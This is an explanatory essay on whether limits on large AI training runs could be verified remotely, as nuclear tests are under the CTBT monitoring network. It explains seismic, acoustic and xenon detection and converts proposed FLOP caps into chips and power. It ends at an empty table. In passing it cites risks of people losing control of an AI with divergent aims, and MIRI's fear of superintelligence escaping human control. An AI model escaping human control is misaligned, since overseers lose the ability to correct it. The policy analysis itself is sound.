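# Can AI training be monitored from a distance, as nuclear tests are?

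## Nuclear tests, AI training runs and what monitoring from a distance means

Remote monitoring means detecting an activity with sensors that need no access to the place where it happens. Nuclear testing is the standard example. When North Korea sets off a nuclear device inside a mountain, instruments in South America record it without needing North Korea's permission. In the 2020s, AI policy researchers began to ask whether states could police limits on the training of very large AI models in a similar way, if they ever agreed on such limits. The comparison is appealing because test monitoring works between governments that distrust each other. But it works because of particular properties of explosions, which are very different from data centers.

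### The test ban and its monitoring network

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device to find out whether the design works and how much energy it releases. That energy, called the yield, is measured in kilotons. One kiloton is defined as 4.184 trillion joules, roughly what a thousand tonnes of TNT release. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Since 1945 states have carried out more than 2,000 tests, 456 of them at the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in present-day Kazakhstan, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

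The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. Its first article obliges each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no minimum yield and no exception for peaceful purposes (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty is based on the idea that a state can hardly develop a new type of nuclear weapon with confidence without testing it, so a ban holds back both newcomers and established nuclear powers.

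Thirty years later the treaty still has no legal force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations (Auer and Prior, 2014, *A new era of nuclear test verification*). The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna preparing for the treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). Ratifications from nine of the 44 states were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, as Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is") explains.

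Even so, states have tested on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, and the last six tests were all North Korean. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing. Russia and China say they are observing a moratorium, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports.

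The treaty provides for a worldwide network to detect violations, the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. The stations record ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, air-pressure waves too low in pitch for humans to hear, and radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 stations as certified at the end of 2025, so the network is already operating, although the treaty is not yet in force.

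The treaty also provides for inspections of suspected test sites, but states cannot request them until it enters into force, so no CTBTO team has ever carried one out. North Korea is a clear example of monitoring done entirely from a distance. It has not signed the treaty or admitted CTBTO inspectors, yet CTBTO credits the network with detecting every test that North Korea has declared.

### Training runs, chips and data centres

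A large AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that sets them. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far the output is from the target, and calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. They then exchange results so that they all apply the same correction before starting the next batch. A big run repeats this cycle for weeks or months on many thousands of chips.

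Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Writers on AI policy often confuse this with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of their day at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and larger runs have followed. The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. A single H100 would need more than three centuries for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips. Newer chips are several times faster and older ones slower, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing capacity.

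The chips sit in data centres, buildings with rows of computer racks, heavy electrical equipment and a cooling plant. The industry states the size of a data centre in megawatts, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. A megawatt, which is a million joules a second, can power somewhat fewer than a thousand H100s, including their servers and cooling.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses a kiloton's worth of energy in under twelve hours, whereas a nuclear explosion releases the same amount in about a millionth of a second. A training run therefore uses enough energy to be noticed, but it does so slowly, and many ordinary installations consume electricity just as steadily, including aluminium smelters, which can draw several times as much power.

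After training, the developer runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference and can take place on the same chips. In the textbook case, training keeps a whole cluster of chips busy on one task around the clock, while inference splits into many small jobs, each on a few chips, and rises and falls with users' daily activity. But developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the system adjusts the model's parameters according to how well each attempt scored. Producing the attempts is inference even though it is part of a training run, so anyone trying to tell the two apart from the outside will have to deal with computations that are both.

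### What an agreement might limit

Agreements to limit AI training are so far only proposals. The risks behind them, according to Wasil and colleagues, include surveillance, autonomous weapons, misuse by malicious actors and people losing control of a powerful system whose aims diverge from theirs. Competition makes all of these worse, because a company or state that fears a rival will not spend years on safeguards. States might therefore cap the size of training runs, require a licence for each one, or hand the most advanced work to a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else. Under any of these rules, a government that holds back while its rival secretly carries on ends up worse off, so Wasil and colleagues expect states to agree more readily to rules that they can reliably verify. For them, verification means reliably detecting a violation before it has given the violator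 a meaningful lead.

Proposals to monitor AI training count arithmetic operations (FLOP) because these require chips, which are expensive physical goods that need buildings and power, while ideas and code are easy to copy and take up no space. Wasil and colleagues concede that no single measure is perfect but defend FLOP as a relatively straightforward place to draw a line. Even with flawless monitoring, a fixed limit would permit more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same amount of computation. If the parties respond by lowering the limit, the monitors have to look for smaller and smaller runs.

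Enforcing a cap on computing capacity, or a duty to report every large data centre, means checking for undeclared sites, which are data centres within the agreement's scope that their owners have not reported. A cap on training runs raises a separate question, whether a known site is doing something forbidden. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as different violations. The two violations also require different evidence. A satellite photograph may reveal an unreported building without showing what it is used for, and a complete log of every chip in a declared data centre does not help to find an undeclared one. Some cases fall between the two, such as a declared site that holds more chips than its owner admitted.

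Nuclear test monitoring has the same gap between detecting something and identifying it, but the gap is narrower. Seismic stations detect and locate an event, but only the detection of radioactive material can confirm that it was a nuclear test, according to CTBTO's *Monitoring Technologies*. Auer and Prior report that 59 of the network's stations recorded North Korea's second test in 2009, but no radioactivity was found afterwards. The missing confirmation mattered little because North Korea had announced the test. When a nuclear explosion is confirmed, that is enough to establish a breach, because the treaty permits none. An AI agreement with a threshold would permit a great deal of training, so a monitor who knew that a site was training a model would still have to find out how large the run was before calling it a breach.

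### Background, discriminants, thresholds and false alarms

A household smoke detector illustrates the remaining terms. It responds to particles in the air, which a fire produces, but burnt toast and steam from a shower can also set it off. The background is everything other than the sought activity that produces similar signals. A discriminant is a measurable feature that separates the sought activity from its background. For example, a fire gives off carbon monoxide but a shower does not, so a detector that also senses the gas can ignore the shower. The detection threshold is the smallest fire that the detector finds with a stated probability, such as 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that set it off. Making the detector more sensitive lowers the threshold and usually raises the false-alarm rate, unless a better discriminant is added.

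On-site monitoring detects an activity with inspectors or instruments inside the facility or on its supply lines. Remote monitoring detects it from a distance, as a neighbour across the street might notice a kitchen fire, and needs a stronger signal. Wasil and colleagues instead classify methods mainly by whether they require the suspect's consent. Their "national technical means" are the methods that a state can use without that consent. These include satellites, but also methods that don't rely on sensors, such as customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

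Monitors of nuclear tests have to distinguish explosions from an enormous but well-studied background of other signals. Seismic stations pick up earthquakes and quarry blasts, and hydrophones pick up whales and ships. Nuclear power stations and factories that make isotopes for hospitals release some of the same radioactive gases as a bomb. Analysts can use the proportions of these gases to tell a bomb from the other two sources because, as Auer and Prior explain, an explosion produces certain forms of xenon in different ratios from a reactor.

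A glossary in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines the threshold as the minimum yield at which a statistically significant percentage of events can be "detected, identified, or characterized", and uses "high confidence" only for at least 90 per cent. A network may have one threshold for detecting an explosion and a higher one for establishing that it was nuclear. Robert Floyd, the head of CTBTO, told reporters in April 2026 that the IMS can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, according to AP. The word "relatively" matters in disputes like the one over Russian and Chinese testing, because if the alleged explosions were below the threshold, the network's failure to detect them neither supports nor refutes the accusation.

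False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because background events far outnumber the events being sought. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna sends out a daily bulletin of detected events, which Auer and Prior say typically has more than 100 entries, or over 36,000 a year. If analysts mistook one in a thousand of these for a nuclear test, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about 36 unfounded accusations a year, compared with six actual tests so far this century. Anyone monitoring AI training would have the same problem, with ordinary data centres and factories in place of earthquakes.

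Nuclear test monitoring works under fairly specific conditions. An explosion sends out signals that the tester can only partly suppress and that reach instruments in other countries. Decades of records have made the normal background familiar, and measurable features distinguish a test from it at yields low enough to matter to a weapons designer. Any test the network identifies is a violation, whatever its size. Which of these conditions hold for AI training?

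## Why a nuclear explosion can be detected across the world

The answer depends on why those conditions hold for explosions. To see why they do, suppose that a state detonates a 1-kiloton device buried in hard rock. This is a small test, with about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, where the rock hides the details of the device and holds back most of the debris. The National Academies' 1997 study *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research* reports that American experience suggests 107 metres of rock will contain the gases from 1 kiloton. The necessary depth grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a test a thousand times larger needs a hole ten times as deep.

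### From the device to the seismometer

The device releases its energy in about a microsecond. The surrounding rock vaporises into a pocket of gas at several million atmospheres, which expands and drives a shock wave outwards. The wave melts the rock near the device and shatters it a little further out. It weakens as it spreads, and beyond a certain distance the rock only flexes and springs back, so the wave continues as an ordinary seismic wave. The explosion leaves a cavity roughly 25 metres in radius, and most of the energy stays behind as heat and broken rock. The National Academies describe the fraction that leaves as seismic waves as small, and seismologists usually put it at around 1 per cent or less.

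The outgoing wave is mainly a P-wave, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel, as air does in a sound wave. P stands for primary, because these waves arrive first, travelling at about 6 kilometres a second in ordinary crustal rock. S-waves, or secondary waves, shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. In perfectly uniform rock an explosion would produce no S-waves, because it pushes equally in every direction. Real rock cracks unevenly and releases strain that had built up earlier, which produces some S-waves. Seismologists call both kinds body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the ground.

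Seismic waves generally speed up with depth, so a wave that sets out downwards bends back and comes up thousands of kilometres away. A P-wave takes about twelve minutes to reach a station 9,000 kilometres from the source. Between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres it loses little strength with distance, as the National Research Council notes, so seismologists can watch a large country from stations outside its borders. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres receive regional waves, which stay in the crust and the uppermost mantle. These are stronger and carry more information, but the crust varies so much from place to place that seismologists have to study each region separately before they can interpret its waves.

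The value of nearby stations became clear when the Soviet Union broke up and the archives of Central Asian stations opened. Western seismologists had already documented most of the 340 Soviet underground tests at Semipalatinsk from afar. With the regional recordings, seismologists found 26 more explosions that nobody had recognised in the distant data, most of them under a kiloton, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

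### Picking out the signal and locating its source

Weather, ocean waves and human activity constantly shake the ground at every station, and a P-wave weaker than this noise would go unnoticed on a single seismometer. Many IMS stations are therefore arrays, typically of 5 to 30 seismometers spread over several square kilometres. A wave from far away reaches the seismometers at slightly different times. A computer can shift the recordings to line up the wave and then add them together, which strengthens the signal while the noise partly cancels. If the noise at each seismometer is unrelated to the noise at the others, 25 seismometers improve the ratio of signal to noise fivefold. The shifts that give the strongest sum also show which direction the wave came from.

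Software then compares the average strength of the vibration over a short recent stretch with the average over a much longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Operators set that level low to avoid missing real events, which produces many useless detections. At the prototype of today's data centre in the 1990s, up to 90 per cent of detections were useless, either because they were spurious or because nothing at other stations matched them. Yet the National Academies also report that in December 1995 analysts had to add by hand about 30 per cent of the detections they used to locate events, because the software had missed them.

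Matching detections from different stations takes the most computing. A weak arrival may come from a small tremor nearby or a larger one far away, and signals from many events overlap. For each point on a global grid and each moment, the software calculates when waves from an event there would have reached each station, then compares those times with the detections. The match is weaker if a station that should have recorded the event did not. An event enters the final bulletin only if at least three of the network's main stations recorded a P-wave from it.

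The arrival times give the location. S-waves fall further behind P-waves the further they travel. At the crustal speeds given above, each second of delay corresponds to 8.4 kilometres, so a one-minute gap puts the source about 500 kilometres from the station. Distances from three stations fix a point on the map. In practice, software adjusts latitude, longitude, depth and time together until the predicted arrivals match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The result is an ellipse that should contain the event with 90 per cent confidence. The ellipse accounts only for measurement errors, so if the assumed wave speeds are wrong for the region, it can be small and in the wrong place.

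The treaty lets inspectors search at most 1,000 square kilometres, so the target is to locate an event within an ellipse no larger than that. In 1995 only 18 per cent of the events in the prototype bulletin met this target. By 2013 the network had many more stations, and 94 of its seismic stations recorded North Korea's third test. Their data let the CTBTO narrow the location to about 180 square kilometres, Auer and Prior report.

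### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists state the size of an event as its body-wave magnitude, written mb. It is based on the logarithm of the P-wave's amplitude, corrected for distance, so one unit more means ten times the ground motion. The National Research Council relates it to the yield Y, in kilotons, by a formula fitted to past tests:

mb = A + B × log₁₀(Y)

The constant B is 0.75 for most past tests above about a kiloton. The constant A depends mainly on how well the rock beneath the test site transmits P-waves. A is 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, northern India and the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, 4.30 for the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya, and 4.05 for Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the wave. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45 in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 in Nevada.

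Because of that difference, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to convert magnitudes into yields. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the formula, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada version would get more than 500 kilotons and report a gross violation. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the two governments settled the matter through close cooperation over their test sites.

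Solving the formula for yield converts the network's detection threshold from a magnitude to kilotons. For events below magnitude 4, the Council sets B to 1.0, because testers are unlikely to bury very small devices at the depths that a B of 0.75 implies, and because the higher value gives larger, more cautious yield estimates. In late 2007, when 38 of its 50 main seismic stations were sending data, the IMS had a 90 per cent probability of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world at three or more stations. That magnitude corresponds to 0.22 kilotons if A is 4.45 and 0.56 kilotons if A is 4.05. In Europe, Asia and North Africa the threshold was magnitude 3.4, or between 0.09 and 0.22 kilotons.

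The 1-kiloton test therefore exceeds the threshold even in the least favourable rock. In Kazakhstan, the most favourable case, its P-wave is about eleven times as strong as needed. Floyd (2026) says in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect 500 tons (0.5 kilotons), near the cautious end of the Council's worldwide range. These figures are for detecting and locating an event. The Council adds that at such low yields, proving the event was nuclear would probably take more evidence, such as radioactive debris or an inspection.

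### Ruling out an earthquake

About 7,000 earthquakes a year, or around 20 a day, reach magnitude 4.0. About 68,000 reach magnitude 3.0, and 209,000 reach magnitude 2.5. Mining companies also set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year, so the daily bulletin from Vienna has more than 100 entries. Lowering the detection threshold by one unit of magnitude catches smaller explosions, but it also brings in roughly ten times as many events that someone has to explain.

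Analysts can rule out some events as nuclear tests by their location. Nobody has drilled a test shaft 10 kilometres deep, so a source clearly below that depth is natural. An event under the ocean floor that sends no explosion signal through the water is not a nuclear test either. Depth is the hardest coordinate to determine, because waves from a deeper source reach all distant stations a little sooner, just as they would if the event had happened earlier. In December 1995 the prototype centre could establish the depth of only about a quarter of its events from the arrival times.

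Analysts classify the remaining events by how the rock moved. An explosion pushes outwards from a small volume in an instant. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other over a larger area and a longer time. The explosion therefore puts more of its seismic energy into short, sharp P-waves, while the earthquake produces stronger S-waves and long, slow surface waves.

The classic way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is to compare body waves with surface waves. An analyst takes the amplitude of the P-wave at each station, corrects it for distance and depth, and averages the results into a body-wave magnitude, mb. The analyst then calculates a surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from the surface waves, which arrive later with about 20 seconds between crests. On a plot of Ms against mb for many events, shallow earthquakes and explosions form separate groups, because an explosion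 has a lower Ms than an earthquake of the same mb. The method needs no station near the source. The National Academies report good separation above magnitude 4.0, so it should just barely work for the 1-kiloton test.

Smaller earthquakes and explosions hardly produce 20-second waves, and noise hides any they do produce. CTBTO uses the method to screen out events that look like earthquakes, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. Even above magnitude 4, the method has come close to failing. It nearly screened out North Korea's first two tests, at magnitudes 4.1 and 4.5, as earthquakes, and CTBTO adopted a new rule in 2010.

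A newer method of telling explosions from earthquakes compares P-waves with S-waves. It works for much smaller events, but it needs a station within regional distance. The analyst keeps only vibrations faster than roughly five a second and measures the strength of the P-waves and of the S-waves that follow them. The analyst then corrects both measurements for how much the crust along that route weakens the waves, which seismologists know from earlier events. The ratio of P to S is high for an explosion and low for an earthquake. At lower frequencies the two groups overlap, and the National Academies show an example in which the ratio doesn't separate them at all for events between magnitudes 3 and 4.

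By 2012 the method had improved so much that the National Research Council described identifying explosions of only a few tons across broad regions of the world. One or two nearby stations can be enough to identify an event, while locating it takes three, so in well-studied regions a network may be able to identify every event it can locate. Identification is harder in parts of the Middle East because the crust there weakens S-waves more than P-waves, which removes the signal that marks an earthquake. Researchers used the region's frequent earthquakes to measure this effect and correct for it.

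A quarry blast is also an explosion, so a high ratio of P to S waves does not distinguish it from a nuclear test. But quarry operators usually fire a row of charges one after another, which makes the signal last longer, and a blast in an open pit also sends a pressure wave through the air that the network's infrasound stations may detect.

Earthquakes and explosions each vary too much for any discriminant to sort every event correctly. The position of the dividing line depends mainly on how many false alarms governments will tolerate in order to miss fewer tests. The CTBTO supplies the data and the screened list of events, and the treaty leaves each state to decide what an event was and who was responsible.

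Few events are hard enough to need a special investigation. The National Academy of Sciences counted one or two a year in the early years of the prototype centre and its successor. They included two mine collapses in 1995, one in the Urals and one in Wyoming, and a small earthquake in 1997 under the Kara Sea, near Russia's former test site on Novaya Zemlya. In August 2000 the network recorded two underwater explosions in the Barents Sea, where a Russian submarine sank. The prototype centre listed about 50 events a day in those years, so routine methods were enough for all but about one in ten thousand.

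### Listening in the ocean and the air

Seismometers monitor for underground tests, which are the most likely kind. A state might also test at sea or in the atmosphere, which is partly why the network has three other technologies.

As you go down from the ocean's surface, the water gets colder, which slows sound. Further down, the temperature levels off but the pressure keeps rising, which speeds sound up again. Sound is slowest in a layer in between, often about a kilometre deep, which oceanographers call the deep sound channel. Sound bends towards slower water, so a wave in this layer keeps curving back into it and can cross an ocean without hitting the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy.

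Six IMS stations have underwater microphones (hydrophones) in or near this channel. Another five use seismometers on islands, which record the vibration when the sound hits the coast. A single hydrophone station can cover an ocean basin. Auer and Prior mention that one off Chile has picked up seismic surveys off Japan. According to the National Academies, one kilogram of explosive in the middle of the channel is enough for many hydrophone systems around the world to detect. The National Research Council gives more cautious thresholds for the IMS, which has few stations and must also cover sources outside the channel. These thresholds are below one ton in most of the open ocean, often below 100 kilograms, and around ten tons near coasts and in inland waters.

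The ocean is also noisy, with ships, whales, breaking ice, undersea volcanoes, earthquakes and the air guns of oil prospectors all putting sound into the channel. Unlike most of these sources, an underwater explosion usually sends out a series of pulses, because its hot gas forms a bubble that swells and shrinks several times as it rises. Explosions also produce plenty of sound above 30 hertz, while most earthquakes produce little. Only a handful of events a year show up on the hydrophones alone, so analysts can study each one closely, although they cannot tell from the sound whether a large explosion was chemical or nuclear. Shipping has also raised the background noise in the north-east Pacific, by 10 to 12 decibels over four decades in the band from 30 to 50 hertz, which is at least a tenfold increase in sound power.

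An explosion in the atmosphere produces infrasound, which is sound too low in pitch for people to hear. The IMS will have 60 infrasound stations, each with several pressure gauges. Pipes radiating from each gauge average out noise from the local wind, which would otherwise hide the signal. Infrasound travels at about 300 metres a second, so it takes some 37 hours to circle the Earth. When a large meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, 20 stations recorded the infrasound over three days as it circled the Earth twice.

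Infrasound is the least sensitive of the four technologies. With 42 stations, the network could detect a 1-kiloton explosion across 80 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the National Research Council expected the full network to cover 90 to 95 per cent. Where stations are dense and high-altitude winds are steady, it can detect explosions of tens of tons. Stations also pick up volcanoes, meteors, storms, supersonic aircraft, rocket launches, the aurora and constant noise from ocean waves. Only a few events a day reach more than one station, but CTBTO at times had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing because it raised too many false alarms. Early software used methods from seismology that ignored how wind bends sound, and researchers later developed new ones.

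### The evidence that an explosion was nuclear

A large chemical explosion can produce any of the signals above, but it cannot produce the mixture of isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) created by splitting uranium or plutonium. After a test in the open air, much of this radioactive debris sticks to dust and drifts with the wind. All 80 planned radionuclide stations pump air through filters, at 500 cubic metres an hour or more, and measure the radiation from what collects there. In most places this is enough to detect an atmospheric explosion of less than a ton. The National Research Council estimates that the worldwide average probability of detecting a 1-kiloton atmospheric test within two weeks is about 97 per cent.

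The rock around an underground test traps the dust but not always the gases. The most useful gas for detection is xenon, which forms almost no chemical bonds and so can pass through cracks without sticking to the rock. Changes in air pressure can keep drawing it to the surface for weeks or months. Half of the radionuclide stations are also to have xenon detectors, which pick up 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or one xenon atom decaying in each cubic metre of air every hour and a half to three hours. If a tenth of the xenon from a 1-kiloton underground test escaped at once, the planned network would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting it within two weeks. The National Research Council gives a lower estimate for real tests, that enough xenon may escape to be detected off site in at least half of underground tests near a kiloton or above, even those by experienced testers.

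Xenon from power stations and medical-isotope factories can match a small leak from a test. A few times a year a sample reaches the highest of the CTBTO's five levels of suspicion and turns out to have such a source. Analysts can tell the two apart by the ratios of xenon-133m and xenon-135 to xenon-133, which are both higher after an explosion than in a reactor's emissions. They have to work quickly, because half of any xenon-135 decays every nine hours, leaving less than half a per cent after three days. They can also use weather records to trace the air back to its likely origin, which may be a known factory. Since June 2013 six producers of medical isotopes have promised to cut their emissions and share the figures, so the monitors have been able to reduce this background, which nobody can do with earthquakes.

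The same decay can date an explosion. Half of any xenon-133 decays in 5.25 days and half of any xenon-131m in 11.8 days, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 keeps rising. Fifty days after a test it is about forty times its starting value, even without counting the xenon-131m that forms later from decaying iodine. In April 2013 stations in Japan and Russia collected air with a ratio that pointed to an event about 50 days earlier, which matched the North Korean test of 12 February. Seismic stations had located the test seven to eight weeks before this air was collected, and their first results had reached governments in little more than an hour.

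### Learning the background

The United States detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by sampling the air. Underground tests were harder to detect, and much of what analysts now treat as routine was still unknown in the 1950s. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether a test ban could be policed. They proposed about 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which they thought could identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons. For underground explosions, they relied heavily on a single American test from the previous year. Further American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and the US government withdrew its support for their estimate.

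The Pentagon's research agency responded in 1959 with a programme called Vela. One branch developed satellites that could recognise the characteristic double flash of a nuclear fireball. Another paid for research on earthquakes and underground explosions, which few scientists had studied until then. Vela equipped about 120 stations in some 60 countries with identical seismographs and gave researchers everywhere access to copies of the recordings. This gave seismologists their first uniform record of the world's earthquakes, which they needed to tell an earthquake from a test. Maps of earthquakes drawn from those recordings also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

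The research continued during and after the negotiations for the present treaty. A trial network began running in January 1995 and catalogued about 100,000 events in five years. Xenon detection was so new in the 1990s that the treaty requires it at only 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations. In 1999 the CTBTO began an international experiment to test the equipment, starting with a single prototype. By 2012 three manufacturers were producing detectors that met the requirements, and researchers had measured normal xenon levels in many parts of the world.

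CTBTO's 2009 budget was 100 million dollars, which covered building and running stations, analysing data and preparing inspections. The United States contributed a quarter of it. Test monitoring costs considerably more than this in total, because host states support the 120 auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and the budget leaves out the national systems of states such as the United States and the half-century of research before the network existed.

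Building the network has taken a quarter of a century. CTBTO had certified three stations by October 2000, 264 by February 2011 and 293 by the end of 2025. Including laboratories, 307 of 337 facilities are certified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The last stations are taking longer to finish because they are in difficult places. For an infrasound station in Antarctica, a team from Alaska needed several years of preparation, a cargo ship, a sailing boat and about eight tons of equipment (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, 2026). CTBTO certified that station on 5 October 2026. Existing stations also break down. In 2010 two of the 11 hydroacoustic stations were not working, one of them because of a tsunami, and CTBTO reported full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time in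 *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

### Six conditions for remote monitoring

Test monitoring works from a distance because six conditions hold at once.

1. The activity releases a large amount of energy suddenly. A kiloton released over half a day, as in a large data centre, would send no shock wave through the rock.
2. The actor can hardly suppress the emission. A tester chooses the site and the depth, but the rock shakes in any case, and keeping all the xenon underground is difficult even for experts.
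3. Some medium carries the emission far. Rock, seawater and air do this without anyone's help, though not equally well everywhere. Where land blocks the deep sound channel, the threshold rises from less than a ton to about ten tons.
4. The monitors know the background. They have recorded so many earthquakes, blasts and factory emissions that they can say what is normal for a region, and they still have to update this knowledge as shipping and industry change.
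5. The activity leaves a marker that nothing innocent produces. The proportions of xenon isotopes come close to this if the gas escapes and a station samples it in time. Without them a monitor may know that an explosion took place but have to infer that it was nuclear.
6. States around the world agree to host sensors. The suspect need not be one of them, since the stations that caught North Korea's xenon were in Japan and Russia. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and still sends their data to Vienna after revoking its ratification, as Floyd told Kommersant. But consent has its price. According to the National Academies, governments kept the hydroacoustic network sparse partly because they did not want it to track their ships and submarines.

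These conditions hold less well for very small or muffled tests. Muffling can weaken the seismic waves by a factor of up to about 70, which would reduce a magnitude 4.3 test to magnitude 2.5. About 570 earthquakes a day are at least that strong.

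## Working out what a prohibited training run would emit

Satellites cannot directly detect a quantity of computation such as 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone judging whether sensors would find a prohibited training run must first convert the legal limit into something with a physical size, such as a number of chips, a load in megawatts or a building with a certain amount of cooling plant. Seismologists do the same when they convert a yield in kilotons into a seismic magnitude, but the conversion for AI needs more assumptions and goes out of date much faster.

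### The limits in published proposals

An early proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), called for governments to ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what they estimated ChatGPT's training had used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the same figure. MIRI is a research organisation whose staff fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction.

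MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so states can't stop people from using them, but they might be able to limit how much people improve them.

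The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware and found numerical limits in four: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

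| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
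| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The second row is less firm than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, above which a run would get closer scrutiny rather than be banned. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, though, so he presumably knows what his group meant. The threshold for Miotti's ban rose from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP between the two documents that carry his name, although the later one requires licences from 10²⁵.

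Existing laws set their thresholds at the upper end of this range, and training above them brings duties rather than a ban. A reader of MIRI's online explanation of its limits pointed out that the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can establish a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous one. It therefore chose a limit on training computation a little below what was used for the best open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on 10²⁴. MIRI accepts this but gives it little weight, and concedes that monitors probably can't police clusters of 16 H100s reliably.

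### From operations to megawatts

The total for a run is a simple product:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵. It never sustains that speed, because it has to wait part of the time for data from its memory or from other chips. For a run that hasn't been heavily tuned, 35 per cent of peak is a reasonable assumption. A thousand H100s then perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

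The power per chip depends on how much surrounding equipment is counted. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with servers and network switches, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt. A value of 1.3 kilowatts lies between the two. The figures in the next table are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

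| Size of run | H100s | Duration | Power | Electricity used | Same energy in kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
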